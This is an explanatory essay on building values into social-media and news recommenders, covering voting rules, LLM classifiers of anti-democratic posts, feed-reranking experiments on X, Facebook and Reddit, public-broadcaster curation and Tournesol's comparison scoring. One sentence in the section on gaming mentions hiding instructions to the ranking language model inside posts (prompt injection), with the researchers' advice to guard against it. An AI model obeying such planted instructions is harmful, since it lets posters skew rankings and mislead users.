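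Stray and colleagues describe how large services usually introduce values into their ranking. Designers notice a problem such as clickbait, pay people to label examples, train software to recognise similar items, and rank those items lower. This has worked for various problems. But designers tend to notice what affects them and the people they know, and their own moral views influence what they count as a problem. Solving one problem can also worsen another. For example, if a company ranks items by viewing time instead of clicks, it may get less clickbait but more compulsive use.

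A broader group of experts does not automatically solve this. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists about thirty values, from privacy and accuracy to awe and tradition. The selection draws on earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people, nearly all from the United States. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The organisers expected an American bias and added sources such as African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. They present the result as a starting point, not a universal list.

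Even people who agree on which values matter may disagree about trade-offs between them. A service that guesses from someone's behaviour that they have a disease might help them get treatment early, but it would invade their privacy. More informative posts may benefit users and society in the long run but bore users in the short term.

Some methods try to estimate the weights from data. Researchers working with Twitter treated the rarely used "see less often" button as a reliable sign that a user did not value a post, and used its statistical links with likes, shares and other actions to estimate how much each was worth. This replaces many arbitrary weights with one assumption, but someone still has to defend that assumption. A person might press the button on an accurate report because the news is upsetting.

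Voting also requires choices that the votes themselves can't settle. In an invented example, ten users rank three feeds:

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Entertainment | Well-being | Accuracy |
| 3 | Accuracy | Well-being | Entertainment |
| 3 | Well-being | Accuracy | Entertainment |

If only first choices count, the entertainment feed wins with four votes. Under a Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the well-being feed wins with 13 points, against 9 for accuracy and 8 for entertainment. The same preferences produce different winners under different voting rules. The organisers also have to decide who may vote, which options go on the ballot, and which rights no majority can override. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* concludes that designers can't avoid such moral choices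 by collecting preferences.

However, they can share the choices with the people affected. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer service that delivers donated food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff worked with researchers to build a model of each participant's priorities, including how to balance efficiency against fairness. For each delivery, the system combined the models' rankings using a voting method called a Borda count. The project's researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people considered it fairer.

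The participants knew what the service was for, and the people who would gain or lose were fairly easy to identify. Those people are harder to identify for a global video service, because its recommendations also affect people who never use it. Users who volunteer for a workshop may also have little in common with those who don't. One option is to give a randomly chosen panel of users time and information to consider a difficult question, as some citizens' assemblies do. The company would then have to decide whether the panel's answer is binding.

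*Project HERMES*, at the Slovak research institute KInIT, found that different groups also have different priorities. When they ranked 31 values, business representatives emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outsiders cared more about users' well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could measure, such as accuracy and transparency. If developers make the final decision, a value may therefore be left out because it is hard to measure, even if everyone else considers it important.

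*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that people need power over how a recommender is designed and evaluated, as well as controls for using it. At Facebook, this could have meant giving users and outside experts a say in whether to extend the 2020 correction. They would have needed the company's test results to choose well, and might still have chosen badly. But they would have had less reason than Facebook's managers to protect the number of comments.

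## What value-based ranking has achieved in experiments

Facebook rewarded comments because it took them as a sign of closer relationships. In more recent experiments, researchers rank posts by what they say. They choose a value, such as respect between political opponents, use software to estimate how far each post supports or damages it, and reorder the feed to match. Some of these experiments have improved people's attitudes, usually slightly.

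### From a value to a score

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole process, which began with a definition that other people could apply. Political scientists had already divided anti-democratic attitudes into eight parts: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of politically charged facts.

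Next, two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each of the eight parts, according to how strongly a post would encourage that attitude, which gave each post a total between 8 and 24. Their agreement was close, at 0.895 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The team then turned its written instructions into prompts for GPT-4, a large language model, refining them on 205 of the posts and testing them on the other 200. In that test, the model's totals agreed with the human ones at 0.78. The team then sorted a feed so that the most anti-democratic posts came last.

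Each step can go wrong, starting with the definition. The instructions for rating "support for undemocratic practices" list three features: actual support for such a practice, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of them gets a 1, one with name-calling or emotion but no actual support gets a 2, and one with all three gets a 3. An ordinary insult therefore gets a 2, while a calm proposal to close polling stations in the other party's areas doesn't fit any rating.

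Raters who agree can also miss the same problem. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice. If the instructions treat emotion as a warning sign, a victim's furious account of police abuse may become less visible, along with a demagogue's speech.

The classifier's overall accuracy can hide serious weaknesses. On support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 matched the human rating for 72.5% of the test posts, but a program that always gave the lowest rating would have matched 99%. GPT-4's errors here barely affected the total because the human ratings for that part hardly varied, but they could matter much more during a disputed election.

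Even a fairly good classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, which is 45 posts. One third of the 135 posts it demotes are not hostile.

Someone must also decide how much the value counts against engagement. In the earlier invented example, the contentious Post B scored 0.34 and Post A scored 0.15. Suppose a classifier finds four signs of hostility in B and none in A, and each sign lowers a post's score by a fixed amount. A moves ahead only if that amount is greater than 0.0475, a quarter of the 0.19 gap between the posts. With a smaller penalty, B still comes first even though the formula includes the value. A very large penalty may harm values that the formula omits.

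The last step is to test whether the new ranking affects people as intended. A test may be too short, or may measure only the outcome the designers hoped to improve.

### Demoting hostile posts

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of seven groups. Six groups read 60 political posts on a mock social media site, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100, called a feeling thermometer. The table compares each group's dislike of the other party's supporters with that of the group whose feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares.

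| Feed | Difference in dislike (points out of 100) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | Yes |
| Anti-democratic posts last | −4.97 | Yes |
| Newest posts first | −4.82 | Yes |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.48 | Yes |
| Anti-democratic posts behind warnings | −3.21 | No |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.95 | No |

Ranking by democratic values clearly did better than ranking by popularity, but no better than chronological order, which needs no classifier. Both may have helped mainly by removing the harm that popularity ranking did. On a large service, however, a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

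In June 2023 the team repeated the test with 558 people, and this time GPT-4 rated the posts for one of the feeds. Dislike of the other side was 5.5 points lower than with the popularity ranking, compared with 5.9 points lower when humans had rated the posts. Neither experiment found that demoting posts significantly changed how long people spent on the feed. The improvement came mostly from people with weak party loyalties, and the first experiment found no change in support for undemocratic practices. Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on a feed made up entirely of politics, a far higher concentration than most people see.

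Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the idea on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They published the final version in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Affective polarisation is hostility towards the other party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, sent it to a language model and reordered it within about three seconds. A political post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the same eight attitudes.

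The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder than theirs. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

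People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, which suggests that the effect was brief.

The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which describes the published version, people whose feeds contained less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they responded to a slightly higher share of what they saw. A company that demotes hostile posts might therefore lose some viewing time.

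### Bridging-based ranking

Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that opposing groups both approve of. An invented example with two political groups shows how this differs from ranking by average popularity.

| Post | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group 2 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Report on road repairs | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

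Ranking by average approval puts the attack post first. A bridging rule that scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates puts the post about road repairs first. This rule measures agreement rather than accuracy, so an accurate report that embarrasses one party could rank below an uncontroversial post. Designers also have to decide which groups count, which is harder in a country with seven parties than in one with two.

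The largest test so far is a field experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two methods of their own. A browser extension applied the methods to participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample of 9,386 Americans included 2,729 in a control group with ordinary feeds.

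Three of the five methods involved bridging in some sense. Diverse Approval came closest to the rule in the table. It replaced posts about political or social issues with posts that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It used predictions because it had no votes from the two groups. The other two methods used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit to promote posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these methods also demoted insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.

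The fourth method, Challenging Stereotypes, added posts in which liberals took typically conservative positions or the reverse. The fifth, Add News, inserted stories matched to the user's interests from 95 credible news sources with varied politics. These stories made up to 15% of the feed.

Stray and colleagues found that, across all five methods together, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. They found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

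Only two methods had a significant effect on polarisation by themselves: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and the method that both promoted bridging qualities and demoted toxic posts (0.042). Diverse Approval did not, so the experiment gives little direct support to bridging in the strict sense. The experiment doesn't refute bridging either, because every method's estimate had the same sign and the sample was too small to tell the methods apart.

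The effect on usage differed between platforms. Treated users spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Nobody knows why, according to the team's announcement, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The result for X still shows that a ranking can reduce hostility without reducing viewing time.

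Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both replaced posts that people may have valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts, and political news is often unpleasant to read. Add News also reduced polarisation the most, but it did not measurably improve users' knowledge of the news, which was its original purpose.

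### Ranking by a user's own values

These experiments all began with values that researchers had chosen. In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users make that choice. The system uses a list of 19 basic values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model gives each post a strength from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each. The post's score is

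score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where w is the user's weight for a value and v is its strength in the post. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbour's kindness, with 6 for caring, scores 6. A post about a charity founder's awards, with 4 for each value, scores 4 − 2 = 2.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater differed from the other raters' average by 1.07. The model did about as well as one person, although nearly a point is a large error on such a short scale. Posts that have nothing to do with a value and posts that contradict it also both get 0. For example, a football score and a post mocking kindness would both get 0 for caring, so a user couldn't rank the mocking post below the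 football score by increasing the weight on caring.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. They showed each participant two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values. In the first experiment, 141 people picked the feed ranked by a single value 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Caring was easy to recognise (89.7%), but people did no better than chance on avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

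A second experiment let 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. People who can't recognise the effect of their own settings will find it hard to correct them, so 19 sliders may give users less practical control than two or three.

X's order was almost unrelated to the order these weights produced. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs were in the same order. The posts nearest the top of X's feeds mostly expressed pleasure and novelty, and fewer were about other people's welfare.

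These experiments show that a system can turn stated values into a noticeably different feed. They didn't measure whether people who used such a feed for a month would be happier with it, think differently or spend less time on X.

### How well ordinary recommenders already match people's values

A system that learns from behaviour might pick up some of a person's values anyway, since those values influence what the person chooses. In *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) tested this with data from the book site Goodreads. He used a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to Schwartz's values. He counted these words in a reader's reviews to profile the reader, and in book descriptions to profile the recommended books. He then used Kendall's τ to compare the order of the values in the two profiles.

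Ten values form 45 pairs. If two profiles agree on the order of 25 pairs and disagree on 20, τ is 5 ÷ 45, or 0.11. Doting found a weak but positive match for the standard recommenders he tested. The match improved when he gave the recommenders the readers' value profiles as an extra input.

This doesn't contradict the result for X, because Doting compared the values in people's reviews with those in their recommendations, whereas the X study compared the order of individual posts. But his measure may exaggerate how much the system learns about a person. Someone who reviews war novels will write about power and danger whether or not they value either, and the descriptions of other war novels use the same words. No reader judged the recommendations, so the improvement shows a closer match between the word counts of reviews and book descriptions, but not whether the books were better for the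 reader.

### Choosing between methods at a public broadcaster

An organisation can also use values to choose a recommender without adding them to the recommender's ranking score. The German public broadcaster ARD did this in spring 2025 on its video service, which reaches about 2.7 million people a day. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week test on 109,318 registered users that compared three personalised methods, a fixed list chosen by editors and a random selection.

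The simplest personalised method was nearest neighbour. If many people who watched a documentary about glaciers also watched one about avalanches, the method treats the two as neighbours and recommends one to viewers of the other. The other two methods, matrix factorisation and a neural network, learn less obvious patterns from the same kind of data.

| Method | Click rate | Share of video played | Share of catalogue recommended | Diversity | Recommendations from the most popular 2% |
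|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Editors' fixed list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |

Among the personalised methods, nearest neighbour kept people watching for the largest share of each video, recommended the largest share of the catalogue and relied least on popular videos. It also got more clicks than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its lists were slightly less diverse than theirs. ARD found no conflict between engagement and two of its three measures of public value.

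The neural network had performed best when the team tested the methods on past viewing data, so a broadcaster that relied on that test would have chosen it. But it did worse with real viewers than another method, and it took nearly four hours to train, compared with 14 minutes for the other.

However, random selection did best on all three measures of public value. These measure how widely recommendations are spread, not whether a programme is accurate, well made or useful to the person who sees it. ARD partly dealt with this by applying hand-written rules to every group, such as removing news more than 48 hours old. The editors' list never changed during the fortnight, so its poor result is weak evidence against lists that editors update every day.

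### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

The effects on polarisation are small. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range past about one person in a hundred. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-point change with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, which is about 0.6 points a year. That comparison mostly reflects how slowly the average moves.

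They also compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points in the earlier X experiment and think the results may be starting to replicate. But the earlier figure measures the change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points measure the change in the gap between warmth towards the two parties. Part of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, so the newer effect on feelings towards opponents is less than 1.5 points.

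The researchers reply that a platform could achieve more than a browser extension. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Friends who became less hostile might also share less hostile material, and publishers and politicians might change what they post. All of this is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it.

They also point out that other methods of reducing polarisation, such as a single conversation or a video, have larger effects (5.4 points on average) that tend to fade. A ranking, by contrast, can keep running. Six months is a better test than one week, although three of the five methods started late because of technical delays. The team's announcement overstates the result by calling the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent". The researchers measured people whose feeds were still under treatment, so the results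 can't show how much of the effect would remain after a platform switched the ranking off.

Dropouts add some uncertainty. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half qualified for the final sample, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant difference between the people who left and those who stayed, so serious bias is less likely.

### Gaming and commercial motives

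None of these experiments could show how creators would respond to a value-based ranking, because a few thousand altered feeds are too few to affect what a party or publisher posts. Some parties and publishers turned to outrage after Facebook's 2018 change, and optimists hope that a value-based ranking would encourage calmer posts instead. But a party could also learn to express contempt politely, or someone could hide an instruction to the language model inside a post (prompt injection). Jia and colleagues advise companies to guard against such attacks and to keep checking the model's ratings against human judgement.

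Companies may have little reason to adopt value-based ranking. Jia and colleagues concede this, but suggest that a platform's long-term survival may depend on its effects on society. That argument is unlikely to persuade managers whose bonuses depend on quarterly viewing time. The increase in time spent on X gives them a better reason to adopt it, but the declines on Facebook and Reddit would be a reason not to adopt it there. Scoring every post with a large language model also costs money, though a company could train a smaller, cheaper model on its ratings.

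Rather than wait for the large platforms, members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would offer value-based feeds to users of Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets people choose how their feeds are ranked. This avoids the problem of the large platforms' commercial motives, but the people who choose a less hostile feed may be the ones who need it least.

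### Whether ranking by values is manipulation

A company that reorders a feed to change how users feel about their political opponents is trying to influence those users, usually without their noticing. In the X experiment, 74.2% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience. These participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas ordinary users would have agreed only to the platform's terms of service.

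The researchers stress that they lowered posts without removing them. Jia, who also worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team was cautious because of possible concerns about censorship. However, the demotion cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91.2%, and for someone who reads only the top of the feed, moving a post that far down has much the same effect as removing it.

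Defenders of value-based ranking answer that a feed has to be in some order, and that every order influences people, including one that maximises engagement. The X experiment supports them, since moving hostile posts up made people colder towards the other party and moving them down made people warmer. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the existing feed is neutral, but a weaker one to someone who objects to deliberate influence, because a company that sets out to change voters' feelings is doing something different from one that changes them as a side effect. The experiment also shows that a platform's owner could use the same tool to increase hostility.

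Jia and colleagues asked participants whether the site had tried to manipulate them, pressure them or make decisions for them. People whose feed demoted or replaced anti-democratic posts were no more likely to think so than people whose feed was ranked by popularity, but people who saw warnings over the posts were much more likely to. The warnings were the only one of the three measures that people could see, so they may have accepted the other two only because they didn't notice them.

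A better defence is to tell people what the ranking is for and let them refuse it. The feeds that users weight by their own values come close to this. An activist might accept a feed with fewer insults, but she could reasonably want to know that similar feeds had also made people feel less warmly towards their own party. Telling people this might weaken the effect, for instance if they went looking for the demoted posts. Researchers could find out by telling half the participants in the next experiment exactly how their feeds had changed.

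## What human curation can and cannot do

In the experiments on value-based ranking, people chose a value and software judged most of the posts by it. Human curation leaves the judging to people, usually editors. It is the most literal way to return decisions to people, but it takes at least four forms, which differ in how much people decide.

| Form | What people decide | What software decides | Example |
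|---|---|---|---|
| Editors choose the order | Which stories appear and where | Little or nothing | A news site's home page |
| Editors choose the pool | What the software may recommend | Which items each user gets | A newsletter that personalises one agency's stories |
| Editors rate items | How much each item matters | The order, based on the ratings | Swedish public radio's news lists |
| Volunteers judge items | Which of two videos deserves more viewers | How to turn the comparisons into scores | The Tournesol project |

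Curating a pool of stories still leaves some editorial work to do. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a newsletter on which researchers test news recommenders. Every story comes from the Associated Press, whose editors set the standards, and software selects from those stories for each reader. But the agency doesn't supply an overall list of the day's top stories, so POPROX would need software to pick its lead story.

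### Editors against software on a news site

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021 draft) describes an experiment that compared editors with a recommender on one of Germany's largest news sites between December 2017 and May 2018. Each time a reader opened the home page, the site randomly showed one of two versions. In one, an editor had ordered all the articles, and every reader got the same page. In the other, the editor still filled the first three places, but software filled the fourth with an article on the topic the reader seemed most likely to click on. The software chose from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already put on the page, and it estimated the reader's interests from their past clicks and what other people were reading at the time.

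Clicks on the fourth place rose by about 4% when software, rather than editors, filled it. This average depends on how visits are compared. The rise appears when the researchers compare each reader's visits with that reader's other visits, which leaves out people who came only once, but a plain comparison of all visits shows a fall of 1.1%. The differences between readers are more informative. Editors did better for people with up to three recorded visits, and software overtook them at about five. For readers with 50 visits, the software's choices got 18.5% more clicks than the editors', and further data added little.

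Editors also outperformed the software on days of surprising news, such as unexpected turns in the talks to form a German government or German gold medals at the Winter Olympics. An editor can recognise an important story before many people have clicked on it. The software also needed constant supervision. In January 2018 a programming error that went unnoticed for six days cut it off from new personal data, and its clicks fell 11% below the editors'.

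The software also narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with an index economists use for market concentration, adding up the squares of each topic's percentage share of clicks. A reader who divides her clicks evenly between politics and sport scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, while one who divides them 80 to 20 scores 80² + 20² = 6,800. For clicks on the fourth place, the index was 6% higher with the software than with the editors, and the effect grew as readers returned. The index covers broad topics, so it doesn't show whether anyone encountered fewer political viewpoints.

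Apart from this index, the researchers judged both sides by clicks, which the software had been designed to maximise. They argue that editors have much the same goal, because the site depends on advertising and the topics editors favour on the home page also get the most clicks. But articles get clicks partly because they are on the home page, so this overlap is weak evidence of what editors want. If an editor put a dry report on flood defences in fourth place because readers ought to know about it, a lack of clicks still counted as a failure.

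Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate in the published version that the best combination of editors and software could produce up to 13% more clicks. A site could, for instance, show the editor's choice to newcomers and personalise the page for regular readers. Editors chose all 80 articles and the top three places in the test, so it already combined the two and can't show how the software would have performed alone. The test also used old technology, based on a method Google engineers published in 2010. A current recommender that can analyse an article's text would probably need fewer visits to match an editor's results.

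The 2021 draft estimates that a 3.75% rise in clicks across the whole site (the 4% figure before rounding) would bring in about $18,000 more a month from advertising. A publisher with 20 million monthly visitors could afford to give that up if it thought its editors' order was better for readers.

Editors can also correct a recommender without ranking anything themselves. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study, almost all the news engineers mentioned rules that the organisation imposes on its recommender, and one said his team had written the rules with the editors. Another engineer recalled that a recommender that matched articles by content had linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The editors told the engineers that this might be inappropriate. The articles were related in subject,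 and click counts might never have revealed the problem.

### What editors favour

German public broadcasters have a legal duty to provide education, information, culture, entertainment and advice. *Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) used 2022 data from a large public video service to test whether the broadcasters' editors follow this mission more closely than software does. The study left out advice, which made up less than 1% of clicks and recommendations.

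| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available videos | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Share of available playing time | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalised recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

Entertainment made up 69% of the editors' recommendations but only 18% of the available videos. De Zoeten and colleagues call recommendations unbiased if they have the same mix as the available videos, and by this standard the editors favoured entertainment more than the software did. The standard is open to question because it would have news clips fill 42% of the page, which few editors would want, since the clips are short and soon out of date. Measured by playing time, entertainment made up 31% of the available video.

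The searches suggest that the editors judged their audience fairly well. When viewers looked for something themselves, 66% of their clicks went to entertainment. But 18% went to culture, which got only 8% of the editors' recommendations and 6% of the software's. Viewers who wanted culture apparently had to search for it. The figures for editors come from 11 days of archived copies of the site, and they don't show how prominent each recommendation was.

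The emphasis on entertainment may also come from managers. SMIT (2025), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, found that Belgium's public broadcasters clearly chose to put fiction and entertainment at the front of their video services, as part of a plan to win regular viewers. Replacing editors with software would not change much if managers gave the software the same aim.

### Ratings from the newsroom

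Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, had about 40 news playlists and web pages in 2020, and its digital editors spent many hours reordering the stories on them. That year it began to hand this work to software, starting with its 26 local newsrooms. Olle Zachrison, the broadcaster's head of digital news development, said editors would rate each story once, before publication, and the ratings would determine the order.

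Editors give each story three ratings. The first is for its size, from "light" to "extraordinary". The second is for public-service value, which is higher if, for example, the reporter went to the scene, covered a neglected area or let the people affected speak. The third is for lifespan, so that a traffic report disappears sooner than an investigation. The system combines the ratings into a score that starts to fall as soon as the story is published.

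Zachrison gives 25 points as an example score for a strong story. Suppose that score halves every two hours, a rate invented here for illustration. After two hours the story has 12.5 points, and a new, ordinary story with 13 points moves above it. If the editor had given the strong story a long lifespan and its score halved only every six hours, it would still have almost 20 points and stay ahead.

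This arrangement saves labour because one judgement can be used in several lists. It also lets people control the order through categories they understand, and an editor who disagrees with the result can see which rating to change. Sveriges Radio left the rating to local desks, which know their audiences and are less likely to favour news from the capital.

However, the ratings only help if editors use the full scale. Zachrison reported that they rated most stories "standard", and the software can only sort stories with the same rating by age. The categories are also debatable. Sveriges Radio gave credit for reports that convey strong emotions, while Jia and colleagues' instructions for rating political posts treated emotion as a warning sign.

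The ratings then changed the journalism. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at Sveriges Radio between 2018 and 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to convey the feeling of being in a place. This matches Zachrison's early impression, and many listeners would probably consider it an improvement. The study concludes that the system influenced the organisation much more through its categories, which raised the status of certain kinds of reporting, than through its sorting.

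The same data let managers audit newsrooms continuously and intervene, so the system that gave editors control over the software also gave managers control over reporters. A reporter who knows that being at the scene earns points may drive two hours to a harbour to record thirty seconds of wind, even if four phone calls would have produced a better story. The fieldwork doesn't establish how often this happened, but any rating that affects prominence gives people a reason to try to raise it. Publishers responded the same way when Facebook awarded points for comments.

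### Language models that imitate editors

In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested whether language models could rate news stories similarly to editors. They did this for the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. The union's news exchange, A European Perspective, receives about 2,000 stories a day. Mel and Noir asked experienced editors and eight language models to rate the same 30 articles for depth of analysis, diversity of voices, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach. Of the 30 editors invited, 27 took part, and many skipped some articles.

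The editors' ratings differed widely. On a diversity scale that ran up to 5, one editor gave the articles an average of 0.18 and another gave them 3.2. If a service relied on whoever was on duty, a story's rating could depend heavily on which editor rated it.

Averages across the panel were much more stable. Mel and Noir report reliabilities from 0.747 for a forward-looking approach to 0.942 for depth, where 1 means that the averages reflect only real differences between articles. These figures apply to the whole panel. With k editors, the reliability of the average, R, is related to that of a single editor, r, by

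R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If ten editors had rated each article, for example, an R of 0.747 would mean an r of only about 0.23. The test therefore compared the models with the average opinion of a group, which is a reasonable target but one that no single editor reliably provides.

The two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each picked four of the panel's top five articles. (Mel and Noir call this a 75% overlap, but their lists show four out of five.) Three models picked three of the five, and the other three picked two. Picking five of the 30 articles at random would match fewer than one on average. The models did less well at judging diversity. They often rated it lower than the editors did, perhaps because they missed voices or places that the text didn't explicitly describe as under-represented.

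Thirty articles are too few to show how the models would handle a war, a hoax or a month of ordinary news. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Mel and Noir want to use the ratings as a threshold, so that editors choose from stories that have already scored well. That would save time, but editors wouldn't see the stories the model wrongly left out, so someone would have to check a sample of the rejected stories too.

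The exchange is small enough for people to manage, although Mel and Noir present automation as an answer to the limits of human work. At five minutes a story, rating each of the 2,000 stories once would take about 21 eight-hour shifts a day. Having a panel of 27 rate every story would take more than 560. A model can estimate the panel's opinion with little human work, as long as editors keep supplying new ratings to test the estimates against.

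### Volunteers who compare videos

Tournesol, a project of a Swiss association, relies on the public to compare YouTube videos. A volunteer selects two videos and moves a slider towards the one that the site should recommend more widely (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, *Tournesol*, 2021). Volunteers can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity and how safe a video is to recommend to all kinds of viewers.

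Tournesol uses comparisons because people use rating scales differently. If strict reviewers rate mathematics videos and lenient ones rate travel videos, the travel videos could get higher marks for reliability despite containing more mistakes. In a comparison, reviewers judge only which of two videos is better and by how much.

Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, explain how the system turns the comparisons into scores. It begins with each volunteer separately and looks for personal scores that best explain where that volunteer put the slider, much as chess ratings explain the results of games. Suppose the slider runs from 0 in the middle to 10 at the end nearest video A. If A's score is d points above B's, the model expects an average slider position of

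s = 10 × (coth d − 1/d)

where coth d is (eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ) ÷ (eᵈ − e⁻ᵈ). A difference of 1 point gives a position of 3.1, and a difference of 2 gives 5.4. If a volunteer puts the slider at 3.1 for A over B, and again at 3.1 for B over C, then A scores about 2 points more than C. The model can therefore rank A and C even though the volunteer never compared them. (A small correction, ignored here, pulls all the scores towards zero.) The method comes from *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023). It guarantees that a video's personal score can't fall when the volunteer's comparisons become more favourable to it.

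Next, the system puts the volunteers' scores on a common scale, using videos that several of them have judged. It then gives each video the level that about four fifths of its scores reach, weighting each score by the volunteer's voting rights. Suppose half the volunteers give one video a score of 2 and the other half give it −1, while everyone gives a second video 0.4. The first video has the higher average, 0.5, but the second wins under this rule because half the volunteers dislike the first. As in bridging-based ranking, a video needs approval from more than one camp. Finally, a formula converts the results to a scale from −100 to 100.

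An open system also has to cope with fake accounts. Tournesol gives full trust to anyone with an email address from an organisation it considers hard to infiltrate, such as the World Health Organization. Trusted volunteers can vouch for others, but trust weakens as it passes on. A fully trusted volunteer who vouches for one person gives that person about 0.13 of a full vote. Accounts without any trust still have a small influence. When the system combines the scores, one full vote can move a video's score by at most 0.1 before conversion to the final scale, or just under 10 points after it.

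These rules guard better against sabotage than against a narrow membership. According to the 2021 paper, checking email addresses in this way excludes most potential contributors, and the trusted addresses include university ones. Vouching lets in more people, but they are likely to be people the first members know. The organisers also set important numbers by judgement. For example, they assume that 15% of the videos rated on Tournesol are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video.

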